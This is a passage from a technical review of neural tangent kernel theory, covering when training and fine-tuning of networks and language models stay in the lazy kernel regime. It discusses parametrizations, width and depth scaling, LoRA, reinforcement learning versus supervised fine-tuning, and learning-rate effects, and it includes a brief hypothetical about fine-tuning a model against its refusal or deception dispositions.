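The values fall towards zero in every row except the last. For any positive k, a sufficiently wide network is lazy, so the infinite-width limit has only two regimes even though the scale is continuous. The part of the output change that the linearized model does not capture vanishes even faster, as n^(−2k).

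Real networks have finite width, and their behaviour changes smoothly along the scale. A network with k = 1/8 and 10,000 units still changes its features by about a third, although the theorem places its infinite-width limit in the kernel regime. Karkada also warns that experimenters unintentionally move along the scale if they widen the network while keeping the output multiplier's adjustable factor fixed. Such an experiment compares different degrees of richness as well as different widths.

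### Standard parametrization at the learning rates people use

Most developers use standard parametrization, which is at neither end of the scale. Its initial weights have a typical size of about 1/√n, it has no output multiplier, and all layers share one learning rate, which developers retune at each model size. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) describes it as still the dominant choice in practice, although muP has become more popular in recent research. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) also calls it the dominant practice for large models and cites the OLMo models. Neither paper establishes which parametrization the developers of the largest proprietary models use.

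In theory, standard parametrization supports premise 1. An SGD step changes each readout weight in proportion to its own hidden feature, so the effects of the n weight changes on the output add up instead of cancelling. The learning rate must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/n to keep the output bounded, and Yang and Hu prove that this puts the network in the kernel regime.

The learning rates that work best in practice shrink more slowly, often as about 1/√n. When the width grows from 1,024 to 4,096, a 1/n rule cuts the learning rate to a quarter, while a 1/√n rule only halves it. Haas and colleagues attribute the stability of training at such high rates to the loss function. With squared error, an output that is far too large produces a large residual and so an even larger next step. With cross-entropy, the corresponding quantity is the difference between a predicted probability and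 its target, which cannot exceed 1 however large the network's scores become. The scores can therefore grow with width while the loss and the hidden features remain bounded.

They prove the following for fully connected networks trained with SGD, over a fixed number of steps:

| Learning rate | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Change in hidden features under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | stable | stable | shrinks as 1/√n |
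| 1/n^(3/4) | blows up | scores grow, training stable | shrinks as 1/n^(1/4) |
| 1/√n | blows up | scores grow, training stable | about the same at every width |
| Higher than 1/√n | blows up | blows up | none to speak of, since training fails |

Language models use cross-entropy, so a wide language model in standard parametrization does not have to be lazy. In the limit at 1/√n, however, the scores grow without bound, and at large widths the network sharply memorizes a training example after a single step. Haas and colleagues suggest that this growth may partly explain why neural networks are often overconfident.

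Researchers disagree somewhat about the role of finite width. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* suggests that practical networks learn features because their width is finite and their learning rates are higher than the kernel theory allows. Haas and colleagues agree about the learning rates but found that two finite-width explanations were not enough. One was that weight updates might align less well with the incoming features than the theory predicts. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, this alignment hardly depended on width even after about 2,000 batches of data. The other was that an early blow-up might correct itself, but in their analysis, a two-layer linear network with squared error still needed a learning rate of order 1/n.

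The effect of width on feature learning also depends on the optimizer. Developers commonly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which approximately normalize the size of the gradient. Under Adam, even a learning rate of order 1/n keeps the hidden layers' updates equally effective at every width, so these layers still learn features at the rate that makes SGD lazy. Haas and colleagues trained GPT-style models with up to 1.4 billion weights and widths up to 4,096. With Adam, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n when the normalization layers had trainable weights, and closer to 1/n when they did not.

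This is the most direct evidence against premise 1 for language models, but it does not cover every layer. The input layer, which turns tokens into vectors, learns less as width grows under standard parametrization. The premise also fits some small networks, such as the three-layer networks in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025), whose features stayed close to their initial values under standard parametrization. In the same experiments, another parametrization changed the features considerably but made them less diverse, so a large change in features is not always useful.

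### Feature learning across realistic widths

muP attracts developers mainly because it saves tuning. Simon and colleagues describe transformers whose best learning rate fell with width under standard parametrization but stayed nearly constant under muP. A developer can therefore find good settings on a narrow model and reuse them on a wide one. The exponents have to suit the optimizer, and work on newer ones continues. Yi (2026), in *MuCon*, for instance, proposes rules for Muon, which equalizes the strength of an update across directions, but does not report which rules laboratories use.

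Wide and narrow networks could learn different features even when their settings stay constant, so Vyas and colleagues compared the features directly. They trained networks of different widths under muP, mostly on data that each network saw only once, and measured how much their losses, predictions on individual test inputs and internal representations differed. Beyond a certain width, all of these became nearly the same. A width of 128 channels was enough for CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, and about 512 was enough for ImageNet, a harder dataset. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000, close to the hidden size of OLMo 2 7B.

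They also trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 under both parametrizations, with the two versions set up to behave identically at 128 channels. As they widened the NTK version, it learned more slowly and its kernel adapted less to the task, while the muP version learned slightly faster with width. The two-layer example predicts this contrast, and here it appears in a nonlinear network trained on real images.

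Networks of different widths agree less as training goes on. On ImageNet and on text, the narrower networks gradually fell behind the wider ones, and the width needed to match the infinite limit grew with training time. The wider networks were still approaching a limit in which features change, so this divergence does not support premise 1. But it makes the results harder to extend to current models. The transformers trained on Wikipedia text had only four layers, and the largest text experiment used 2.5 billion tokens, while OLMo 2 7B was trained on more than a thousand times as many. Simon and colleagues make the related point that the theory describes very wide networks, whereas developers train models whose widths are far smaller than their datasets.

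### Depth has its own scaling

Many model families keep their width at about 100 times the number of layers as they grow. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this convention to early scaling experiments. muP was designed for growth in width and gives no rule for adjusting a network as it gets deeper.

According to a forum reply cited in the first section, adding depth moves ordinary networks away from the NTK limit. Simon and colleagues associate this effect, which depends on the ratio of depth to width, with networks that lack residual connections. Transformers have residual connections, so each block adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. The depth-to-width ratio is therefore a weaker guide to laziness in OLMo 2 than it first appeared.

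In a residual network with D blocks, the designer can multiply each block's contribution by D^(−p), with p between 1/2 and 1. Dey and colleagues analyse a simple block with two weights, u and v, which adds D^(−p)vuh to the running total h. For the total to change by a similar amount at every depth, each weight must change by order D^(p−1). The part of the block's change that is linear in these weight changes is then of order 1/D, and the part from their product is of order D^(p−2), so the ratio of the second to the first is of order D^(p−1).

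With p = 1, this ratio stays the same at every depth. With p = 1/2, it shrinks as 1/√D, to about an eighth at 64 blocks and a sixteenth at 256. In this case, each block behaves more like its linearized version as depth grows, so in this block-by-block sense, adding depth alone can make a network lazier.

Dey and colleagues compared these choices in transformers of up to 1.9 billion weights, measuring how much computation each needed to reach a given loss.

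| Shape of the model | p = 1/2, compared with plain muP | p = 1, compared with plain muP |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,984, 32 layers | 19.6% more | 11.8% less |
| Width 832, 179 layers | 23.7% more | 34.4% less |

The advantage of p = 1 was largest in the deep, narrow model. Dey and colleagues suggest lazy training in the blocks as one possible explanation. Another is that the best learning rate stayed the same under p = 1 as they added layers but drifted under the other rules, so the deeper models using those rules trained with poorly tuned settings. Simon and colleagues think it is still unclear which of the two depth limits is more important to study.

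## Kernel theory and tests for fine-tuned language models

Premise 2 is that fine-tuning from pretrained weights is lazy. Width alone cannot guarantee this, because a network under muP keeps learning features at every width. Malladi and colleagues proposed a different cause: the pretrained model can often already do most of what fine-tuning requires. They wanted to explain why a model with over 100 million weights does not overfit when it trains on a few dozen examples, and why adding a prompt changes the result so much.

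### The kernel at pretrained weights

The NTK can be computed at any weights, and at pretrained weights it is called the empirical NTK. Unlike the infinite-width kernel at random initialization, which depends only on the network's design, the empirical NTK also reflects what the network has learned. A model that trains lazily from pretrained weights can therefore still use good features. Wei and colleagues found that regression with the empirical NTK came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks.

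A language model's kernel also depends on how one poses the task. Malladi and colleagues worked with RoBERTa, which was pretrained to fill in blanks in text. In prompt-based fine-tuning, one can classify a review by appending "It was" and a blank, then comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". This keeps the pretrained readout, whereas standard fine-tuning puts a new, untrained classifier on top of the hidden features.

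They say that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

- Linearization: each training step changes the output by about as much as the gradient predicts.
- Fixed features: the gradient of the output on any input stays about the same as before fine-tuning.

The "features" in the second condition are tangent features. If both conditions hold, fine-tuning amounts to kernel regression on top of the pretrained model's output.

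The usual NTK describes SGD, whereas developers mostly fine-tune with Adam. Early in training and at a small learning rate, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues derived the matching kernel. With r′ as the residual on the training input x′, one step changes the output on x by

Δf(x) ≈ η × sign(r′) × [∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))]

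Suppose a network has two weights, with tangent features (0.1, 1) for x and (1, 0.01) for x′. The ordinary kernel is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, because the second weight hardly affects the output at x′. The sign-based kernel is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, because Adam moves the second weight as far as the first. It is also asymmetric, since exchanging x and x′ gives 1.01.

This formula covers only the early stage of training. Later, Adam's updates depend on the whole history of gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, which found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large. The simplification seems harmless for short fine-tuning runs, since replacing Adam with pure sign updates gave similar accuracy on most of the tasks Malladi and colleagues tested, and higher accuracy on several.

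### Laziness from a small residual

Malladi and colleagues call a task, including its prompt, natural if the pretrained model's residual on every example goes to zero as the model's width goes to infinity. Their main theorem is that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour in this limit, provided that the network's outputs stay bounded and training can change them. The theorem applies to transformers and most other architectures.

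The proof uses the fact that a training step changes each layer's weights in proportion to the residual r. The resulting change in the output has a part proportional to r, which the linearized model captures, and a part proportional to r², which comes from the product of changes in two layers. Malladi and colleagues work this out for a three-layer linear network under muP. During pretraining, the residual is not close to zero, so both parts matter at any width and the network learns features. During fine-tuning on a natural task, the residual is close to zero, so the r² part is negligible compared with the r part.

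The two-layer linear network with the multiplier 1/n from the previous section gives exact numbers. Suppose it has learned to output 1 on the input x = 1 and is then fine-tuned with very small steps toward a new target for the same input.

| New target | Starting residual | Movement relative to the pretrained weights | Change in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.35% | +0.5% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 3.5% | +5% |
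| 2 | 1 | 31% | +58% |
| −1 | −2 | 77% | falls by 29%, then returns to its starting value |

None of these numbers depends on the width. The network learned rich features during its first round of training, and whether the second round is lazy depends only on how much the output has to change. In the last row, comparing the kernel before and after training would show no change, although the weights moved by three quarters of their length.

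In the random-initialization theory, Chizat and colleagues' criterion κ becomes small because its ratio of derivatives shrinks with width. In Malladi and colleagues' theory, κ becomes small because the residual shrinks, so the ratio need not. This solves the first section's puzzle of how rich pretraining and lazy fine-tuning can happen in the same network at the same width. It also means that width matters only indirectly, since a wider model is lazier to the extent that it is better at the task before fine-tuning starts.

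A residual that shrinks as n^(−d) raises the previous section's exponent k by d. A network pretrained under muP has k = 0, so its fine-tuning has k = d. If d is zero, fine-tuning is as rich as pretraining. Malladi and colleagues state explicitly that if pretraining learned features, fine-tuning does not show kernel behaviour without the natural-task condition.

For Adam, the theorem also assumes that the fine-tuning learning rate is the pretraining rate scaled down in proportion to the largest starting residual. This assumption is needed because Adam's early steps depend only on the sign of the residual, so a small residual does not make them smaller. Developers do fine-tune at lower rates, but they don't use this rule to set them.

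The natural-task condition is demanding because it applies to every example, and some examples have no clear answer. On SST-5, which asks for one of five grades of sentiment, RoBERTa reached only 53.5% accuracy even after fine-tuning on 512 examples per grade. A model of any width would probably still have a large residual on many SST-5 sentences.

In a preliminary check, Malladi and colleagues compared the average size of the residual in RoBERTa-base, which has a hidden size of 768, and RoBERTa-large, which has 1,024. A model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half would have a value of 0.5. The value was lower in the larger model on four of nine tasks, the same on two and higher on three. The largest fall was from 0.32 to 0.25, on film reviews, and no value in either model was below 0.25. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width,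 and a single step from 768 to 1,024 is weak evidence about a limit. Still, the results show no sign that the residual approaches zero as width increases.

### Fourteen tasks on one model

The experiments used RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, covering sentiment, subjectivity, question type, news topic, paraphrase, and whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, Malladi and colleagues drew five training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They fine-tuned the model on each set and also solved the corresponding kernel regression. They ran a smaller comparison with 512 examples per class.

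The table gives average test scores, first for fine-tuning with SGD and then for the kernel. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for MRPC, which uses F1, a combination of precision and recall.

| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative) | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 60.0 / 60.0 | 68.9 / 66.5 | 76.3 / 74.2 |
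| MRPC (paraphrase or not) | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |
| MNLI (like RTE, with three answers) | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
| TREC (six types of question) | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |

On SST-2, the kernel nearly matches fine-tuning at every training set size. On TREC, it trails fine-tuning by 24 points with 16 examples. On MRPC and MNLI, the gap widens as the training set grows, which suggests that fine-tuning learns something on those tasks that the pretrained tangent features cannot capture.

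By Malladi and colleagues' count, the kernel solves 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of these also show kernel behaviour during fine-tuning. The counts depend on thresholds that they set by hand:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The kernel solves the task | It reaches at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance |
| Linearization holds | The linearized model achieves at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning brings |
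| Features are fixed | Kernel values change by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their starting size |

They chose these for ease of presentation and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers, which are mixed. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning with Adam raises accuracy from 79.0% to 89.3%. The linearized model reaches 88.6%, which is 93% of the improvement. On SST-5 it achieves only about 65% of the improvement, but this also passes. On MNLI with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 48.1% to 56.8%, while the linearized model scores 43.6%, worse than before fine-tuning.

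The threshold for fixed features is looser still, since a relative change of 2.0 allows a typical kernel value to move by twice its original size. With 16 examples per class and SGD, the average change was 14% on MR, a set of film reviews, and 39% on SST-2. With 64 examples, it was 66% on SST-2 and 141% on MRPC. Values that start near zero can inflate these averages, but the theorem requires the change to vanish. These results are good evidence that a linear approximation often predicts the outcome of a short fine-tuning run, but much weaker evidence that the network's internal features stayed fixed.

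Removing or simplifying the prompt hurt the kernel more than it hurt fine-tuning. On CR, a set of customer reviews, with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning scored 94.3% with a prompt and 92.7% when a new classifier replaced it, while the kernel fell from 93.7% to 82.6%. In another test, on SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the prompt was just a blank after the sentence. Fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, close to its usual accuracy, but the kernel dropped to 78.3%. The model, its width and the training examples were the same, so changing the wording of the task was enough to produce this ten-point gap.

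Malladi and colleagues explain most failures this way. The TREC prompt is little more than a colon, which gives little indication that the model should name a type of question. For MNLI, placing the label word "Maybe" between two sentences often produces ungrammatical text.

The natural-task account does not explain all the results. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa performs near chance on RTE and MRPC, so its residuals there are large, but the kernel solves both. On MNLI the model starts well above chance, and the kernel does poorly. Malladi and colleagues call the behaviour of tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another a deeper mystery. Small training sets and low learning rates may keep fine-tuning close to linear even where the model starts mostly wrong. If so, the theorem describes one of several causes of laziness.

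All these kernel measurements come from a single model with a hidden size of 768. They show that fine-tuning can be close to lazy at that width, but premise 5 depends on a trend across widths, which measurements of one model cannot establish.

### A kernel account of low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to W. For a square matrix of width 768 and a rank of 8, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 589,824 to 12,288, about 2%. It is not obvious why such a restricted update should work nearly as well as a full one.

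The kernel view offers a short explanation. Let x be the input to a layer, and let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to that layer's output. With full fine-tuning, the layer contributes (g · g′)(x · x′) to the kernel. In LoRA, A starts with random values and B starts at zero. Changing A then has no effect on the output, so only B contributes, and the layer's contribution becomes

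(g · g′)(Ax · Ax′)

Multiplying by A projects each input onto a few random directions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections approximately preserve inner products if there are enough directions, and the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. The LoRA kernel is then close to the full fine-tuning kernel, so in the kernel regime the two methods train the model in nearly the same way.

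The proven bound is too weak to cover normal use. Malladi and colleagues' formula requires a rank of about 360 to keep every kernel value of one layer, with 95% probability, within half the maximum possible size of its value under full fine-tuning, and that is for only 32 training examples. Their experiments used a rank of 8, where the bound gives no guarantee. A separate part of the argument, which shows that LoRA training is itself lazy, has the rank grow in proportion to the width, but LoRA is appealing because the rank can stay small.

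In practice, LoRA with rank 8 performed about as well as full fine-tuning when trained on 64 examples per class. It scored 90.0% against 89.7% on SST-2, and 73.8% against 72.8% on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. With 16 examples per class, it scored five points lower than full fine-tuning on QNLI.

If the LoRA kernel approximates the full fine-tuning kernel, LoRA changes the model's outputs in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning, both on the training set and on other inputs. This account therefore implies that restricting an update to few directions does not help preserve the model's existing behaviour. The explanation applies only where full fine-tuning already shows kernel behaviour.

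### A theory that needs lazy pretraining

A more recent theory avoids the natural-task condition. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, ask why a few passes over the data are usually enough for fine-tuning. They study pretrained transformers fine-tuned to predict a number. The theory allows an ordinary-sized residual on each example, so the pretrained model need not be nearly right.

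The analysis splits the error of the fine-tuned model into three terms: what the model has yet to learn, the noise it has fitted in the training labels, and the accumulated change in the kernel. Up to a certain time, the bound on the sum of the first two terms falls as training continues, while the third can only grow. The best time to stop is when the total is smallest, and the squared error is then at most of order 1/√N, where N is the number of fine-tuning examples. This time comes earlier when the pretrained model is closer to the target.

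Controlling the kernel term requires fine-tuning to be lazy, which Sun and Raskutti derive from the pretraining. They first show that the gradient changes slowly within a small region around the random starting weights, with a radius that shrinks as 1/√n, and then that pretraining ends inside this region. Fine-tuning starts there and moves a similarly small distance, so it stays in a slightly larger region where the gradient still changes slowly. The kernel therefore changes by at most order 1/√n, and the fine-tuned model differs from its linearized version by a similar amount, up to a logarithmic factor.

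The argument about durable behaviour requires rich pretraining, but the second step assumes that pretraining is not rich. A square weight matrix of width n, with initial weights of typical size 1/√n, has a Frobenius norm of about √n. In this theory, pretraining moves the matrix by only 1/√n, which is a fractional change of order 1/n. The learning rate of order 1/n leads to the same result, since SGD at this rate puts a network in standard parametrization in the kernel regime.

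Sun and Raskutti also extend the theory to models with a new readout. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining in the kernel limit gives such a model no advantage over random weights, so the error bound may be correct but cannot explain why pretraining helps. The theory also applies to a slightly modified transformer, which divides attention scores by the width instead of its square root.

Sun and Raskutti tested a different prediction on GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion weights. The theory implies that a task needs fewer examples if the kernel's eigenvalues fall off faster, because most of the task then lies in a few patterns that the model learns quickly. They estimated the rate of decay from 100 examples of each of six tasks, divided into two groups of three. In each group, the ranking by decay matched the ranking by performance. On Amazon reviews, which had the fastest decay,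 the model approached its best accuracy with fewer than 500 examples. These results support using the empirical NTK to judge how hard a task is for a given model. The experiments did not test whether the kernel stayed constant or whether wider models are lazier.

### Larger models and other kinds of training

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested linearization in more recent language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. For pairs of published models, one fine-tuned from the other, they inserted the difference in weights into the linearized version of the starting model. They then used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the linearized model's next-token probabilities were from those of the real fine-tuned model.

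| Fine-tuned model | Type of training | KL divergence from the linearized model |
|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, on example answers | 12.73 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.06 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, code | 0.125 |
| Polaris-4B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.052 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised, on example answers | 17.95 |
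| GT-Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.042 |

The linearized model described reinforcement learning well, but its token probabilities had little or no correlation with the real ones in models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The hidden features and the empirical NTK also changed much less under reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues measured the NTK on 256 examples before and after fine-tuning a model with 3 billion weights. Even under reinforcement learning, the linear approximation began to fail when training went on much longer.

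Malladi and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning was often close to linear, but their runs used a few dozen short examples with one-word answers, whereas the supervised models in the table learned to write long chains of reasoning, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A small residual may also explain why the reinforcement learning models in the table differ from the supervised ones. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which must already have been fairly likely under that model, while example answers from elsewhere can be very unlikely under the starting model. This explanation remains a conjecture, because Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the starting residual and the published models differ in data and training methods.

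The table does not show an effect of width either. The supervised model with 8 billion weights was further from linear than the one with 1.5 billion. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, the larger ones were slightly closer to linear, but their starting models and training data also differed.

The closest evidence for a trend with model size comes from models that process images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares ordinary and linearized fine-tuning in several sizes of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Ordinary fine-tuning was always the most accurate, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. The paper attributes this to larger models having more spare weights, which keeps them closer to their kernel approximation. But the larger models may also have had less left to learn, and the small-residual account would then predict the same trend.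 The comparison does not separate width from depth or from starting accuracy. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models, but it regularizes fine-tuning to make it behave linearly, so its results cannot show that unregularized fine-tuning becomes lazy with size.

### Training against an existing disposition

Premise 5 is about later training that opposes what a model has learned, the case where the natural-task condition is least likely to hold. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, and someone fine-tunes it to comply. At the point where the answer turns from refusal to compliance, the target has a probability of about 0.01, so the residual is about 0.99. A larger model that refuses more reliably, complying only 0.1% of the time, starts with a residual of 0.999. The theorem applies only if the residual goes to zero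 as models widen, but here it goes to one because the earlier training worked well. The same problem arises when a developer tries to train deception out of a model that deceives reliably.

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) derive how far one pass of fine-tuning moves the hidden features just before the readout, assuming that training stays in the kernel regime. The movement is proportional to the gap between the target and the predicted probability. This helps to explain why training a new readout first, and then the whole network, preserves pretrained features better than training the whole network from the start: the first stage closes much of the gap before the features can move. Fine-tuning against a disposition starts with a large gap, so by this formula the features should move more.

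A defender of premise 2 could reasonably make two replies. First, the large residual may affect only a few tokens. Once an answer has begun with words of agreement, a capable model may predict the rest easily, so the average residual over the whole answer could be small. Second, RoBERTa's fine-tuning on MRPC was roughly linear although the model started near chance, so a large residual does not always take a real network out of the lazy regime. Either reply could be right for a particular model, but it would need support from measurements of training that reverses a disposition. The experiments described here trained models to classify text and images, solve mathematical problems and write code.

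## What takes fine-tuning out of the lazy regime

A small starting residual favours lazy fine-tuning, but developers also influence how lazy it is through the learning rate, the number of steps and any penalty on moving the weights. The pretrained model matters too, because its weights and features determine how much it has to change to learn a new task. All of these can vary at a fixed width.

### Lazy or rich fine-tuning at infinite width

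*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) develops a theory of pretraining and fine-tuning with a separate richness for each stage. The loss uses the network's output divided by γ₁ during pretraining and by γ₂ during fine-tuning. Training becomes lazy as γ approaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies the output, so small weight changes are enough to fit the data, as with a large α in Chizat and colleagues' experiments.

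The networks are infinitely wide and use muP. In a two-layer network, the input to a hidden unit then has three parts:

h(x) = random start + γ₁ × (sum of pretraining updates) + γ₂ × (sum of fine-tuning updates)

When γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ is close to zero, the network learns features during pretraining and keeps them during fine-tuning. When both are 1, its features change in both stages. The width is infinite in both cases, so width alone does not determine whether fine-tuning is lazy.

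We can see the effect of γ₂ in the two-layer linear network from the previous sections. After the network has learned to output 1 on the input x = 1, we subtract 1 from its output, divide the difference by γ₂, and train the network to raise the result from 0 to 1. The output before this rescaling only has to rise by γ₂, so the weights move as far as they did in the previous section for a starting residual of γ₂. They move 31% when γ₂ = 1 and 0.35% when γ₂ = 0.01.

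Lauditi and colleagues compared the theory with two-layer ReLU networks of 20,000 units. In one experiment, a network learned a linear function of 100-dimensional inputs from 1,000 examples, then the square of that function from 100. A higher γ₂ sped up early learning of the second function but made the network forget more of the first. An intermediate value worked best overall. In another experiment, a network learned to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 from 10,000 images, then two other classes from 200. Pretraining reduced the test error at every γ₂ they tried, and the infinite-width equations predicted the results well.

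These networks are almost five times as wide as OLMo 2 7B, yet their features still changed during fine-tuning when γ₂ was large. They are also far simpler than language models, whose developers do not set γ₂ directly. The richness of a language model's fine-tuning depends on more familiar settings.

### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

The most direct way to make fine-tuning lazier is to penalize movement. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls the weights θ toward their pretrained values θ₀:

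(λ/2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here λ is the strength of the pull. For squared error, they prove that after a training time t the weights have moved at most

2 × G × R × (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where R is the size of the starting residual and G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient. Without the penalty, the last factor becomes t, so the limit grows in proportion to training time. With λ = 1, that factor never exceeds 1, however long training lasts.

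Their bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the linearized model's is weaker. It keeps growing with time, and part of it remains even under a very strong penalty. One reason is that the proof compares a penalized network with a linearized model that trains without the penalty.

Afzal and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-base, using LoRA with rank 8. They applied the pull only where moving further from the pretrained weights would no longer lower the loss. The table shows the distance the weights moved, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and linearized models' predictions, and accuracy in percent. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

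| Strength λ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: KL | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: KL | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.210 | 79.67 | 2.519 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 0.160 | 80.15 | 1.589 | 0.578 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.179 | 80.24 | 0.520 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.138 | 79.57 | 0.336 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 0.106 | 74.59 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

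On CoLA, a strength of 10 reduced the distance by almost two thirds and the KL divergence by about a third, with hardly any loss of accuracy. A strength of 50 lowered accuracy by five points.

The gap to the linearized model does not shrink steadily as the penalty grows. On CoLA, the gap was almost as large at a strength of 5 (0.200) as with no penalty. On SST-2, the weights moved 59% further with no penalty than at a strength of 0.1, yet the model without the penalty ended up slightly closer to its linearized version. The distance the weights move is therefore an unreliable guide to how nonlinear fine-tuning was. Direction also matters, because the output curves more along some directions than others.

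The analysis covers only fine-tuning with this penalty. The workshop version, *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization*, states that fine-tuning large language models "is not always well captured by a linearized approximation".

### Learning rate and training length

The theorems about constant kernels assume small steps, and the linear network that Lewkowycz and colleagues studied left the lazy regime when the learning rate was too high. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for a related effect in language models. They took four models that generate text token by token, each with about 1 billion weights (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3), and fine-tuned them on the preferred answers in a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. Each run used a constant learning rate after a short warm-up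 and lasted up to 30,000 steps.

Models fit the data sooner at a higher learning rate, so Rofin and colleagues compared them at equal training loss. They tested general abilities with six multiple-choice benchmarks, including school science questions and common-sense reasoning. Fine-tuning always lowered the average score, and at equal training loss, the drop was larger for models trained at higher learning rates.

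Hidden features also changed more at higher learning rates when models were compared at equal training loss. Rofin and colleagues measured this change as the average angle between the directions in which a layer's activations varied most before fine-tuning and those in which they varied most afterwards. In Gemma 3, a second measure agreed almost perfectly with this one. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features.

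Their explanation is that, within a single step, the angle the features turn through grows roughly in proportion to the step's length, while each extra bit of length lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of length s turns the features by s and lowers the loss by 2s − s². A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.19, so the features turn by 0.53 per unit of loss removed. A step of 0.5 lowers it by 0.75, so they turn by 0.67 per unit, about 27% more. Larger steps therefore change the features more on the way to the same loss.

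Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight changes cannot explain the difference, since all the models reached the same loss. This does not follow, because models can perform about equally well after their weights have moved very different distances, as the penalty experiments on CoLA show. Higher rates may cause more drift partly because they move the weights further.

The length of training also matters. Without a penalty, Afzal and colleagues' limit on movement grows with time. But in Rofin and colleagues' experiments, the angle rose fastest during the first steps, and the differences between learning rates appeared early. With a second dataset, Tülu 3, most of the forgetting also happened near the start. A short run at a high learning rate may therefore be less lazy than a longer run at a lower one.

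These experiments used small models and compared training loss, so they do not show which learning rate works best on new instructions. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest rate that does not reduce performance on the fine-tuning task.

### Sharpness left by pretraining

Whether a learning rate counts as high depends on the model's sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Gradient descent becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For a lazy network with squared error and one training example, sharpness is approximately the kernel value K, which gives Lewkowycz and colleagues' learning-rate threshold of 2/K.

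When a network trains at a constant learning rate η, its sharpness often rises to about 2/η and stays near that value. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and cutting it to a tenth raises 2/η tenfold. The finished model may therefore be sharper, so that the same fine-tuning learning rate changes its features more.

Calculating the eigenvalue is impractical for a model with billions of weights. Rofin and colleagues instead added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. They applied this method to SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for much of pretraining before lowering it. The estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 from different points in its pretraining, forgetting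 and feature change also increased at the stage when the learning rate fell.

The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate caused the change in sharpness, but a direct test did not confirm this, so the link in these models is so far only a correlation. Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM3's pretraining at step 3.8 million and ran it for 2,000 more steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with the rate lowered to zero over the second half. Sharpness developed similarly in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their different training data affected the result.

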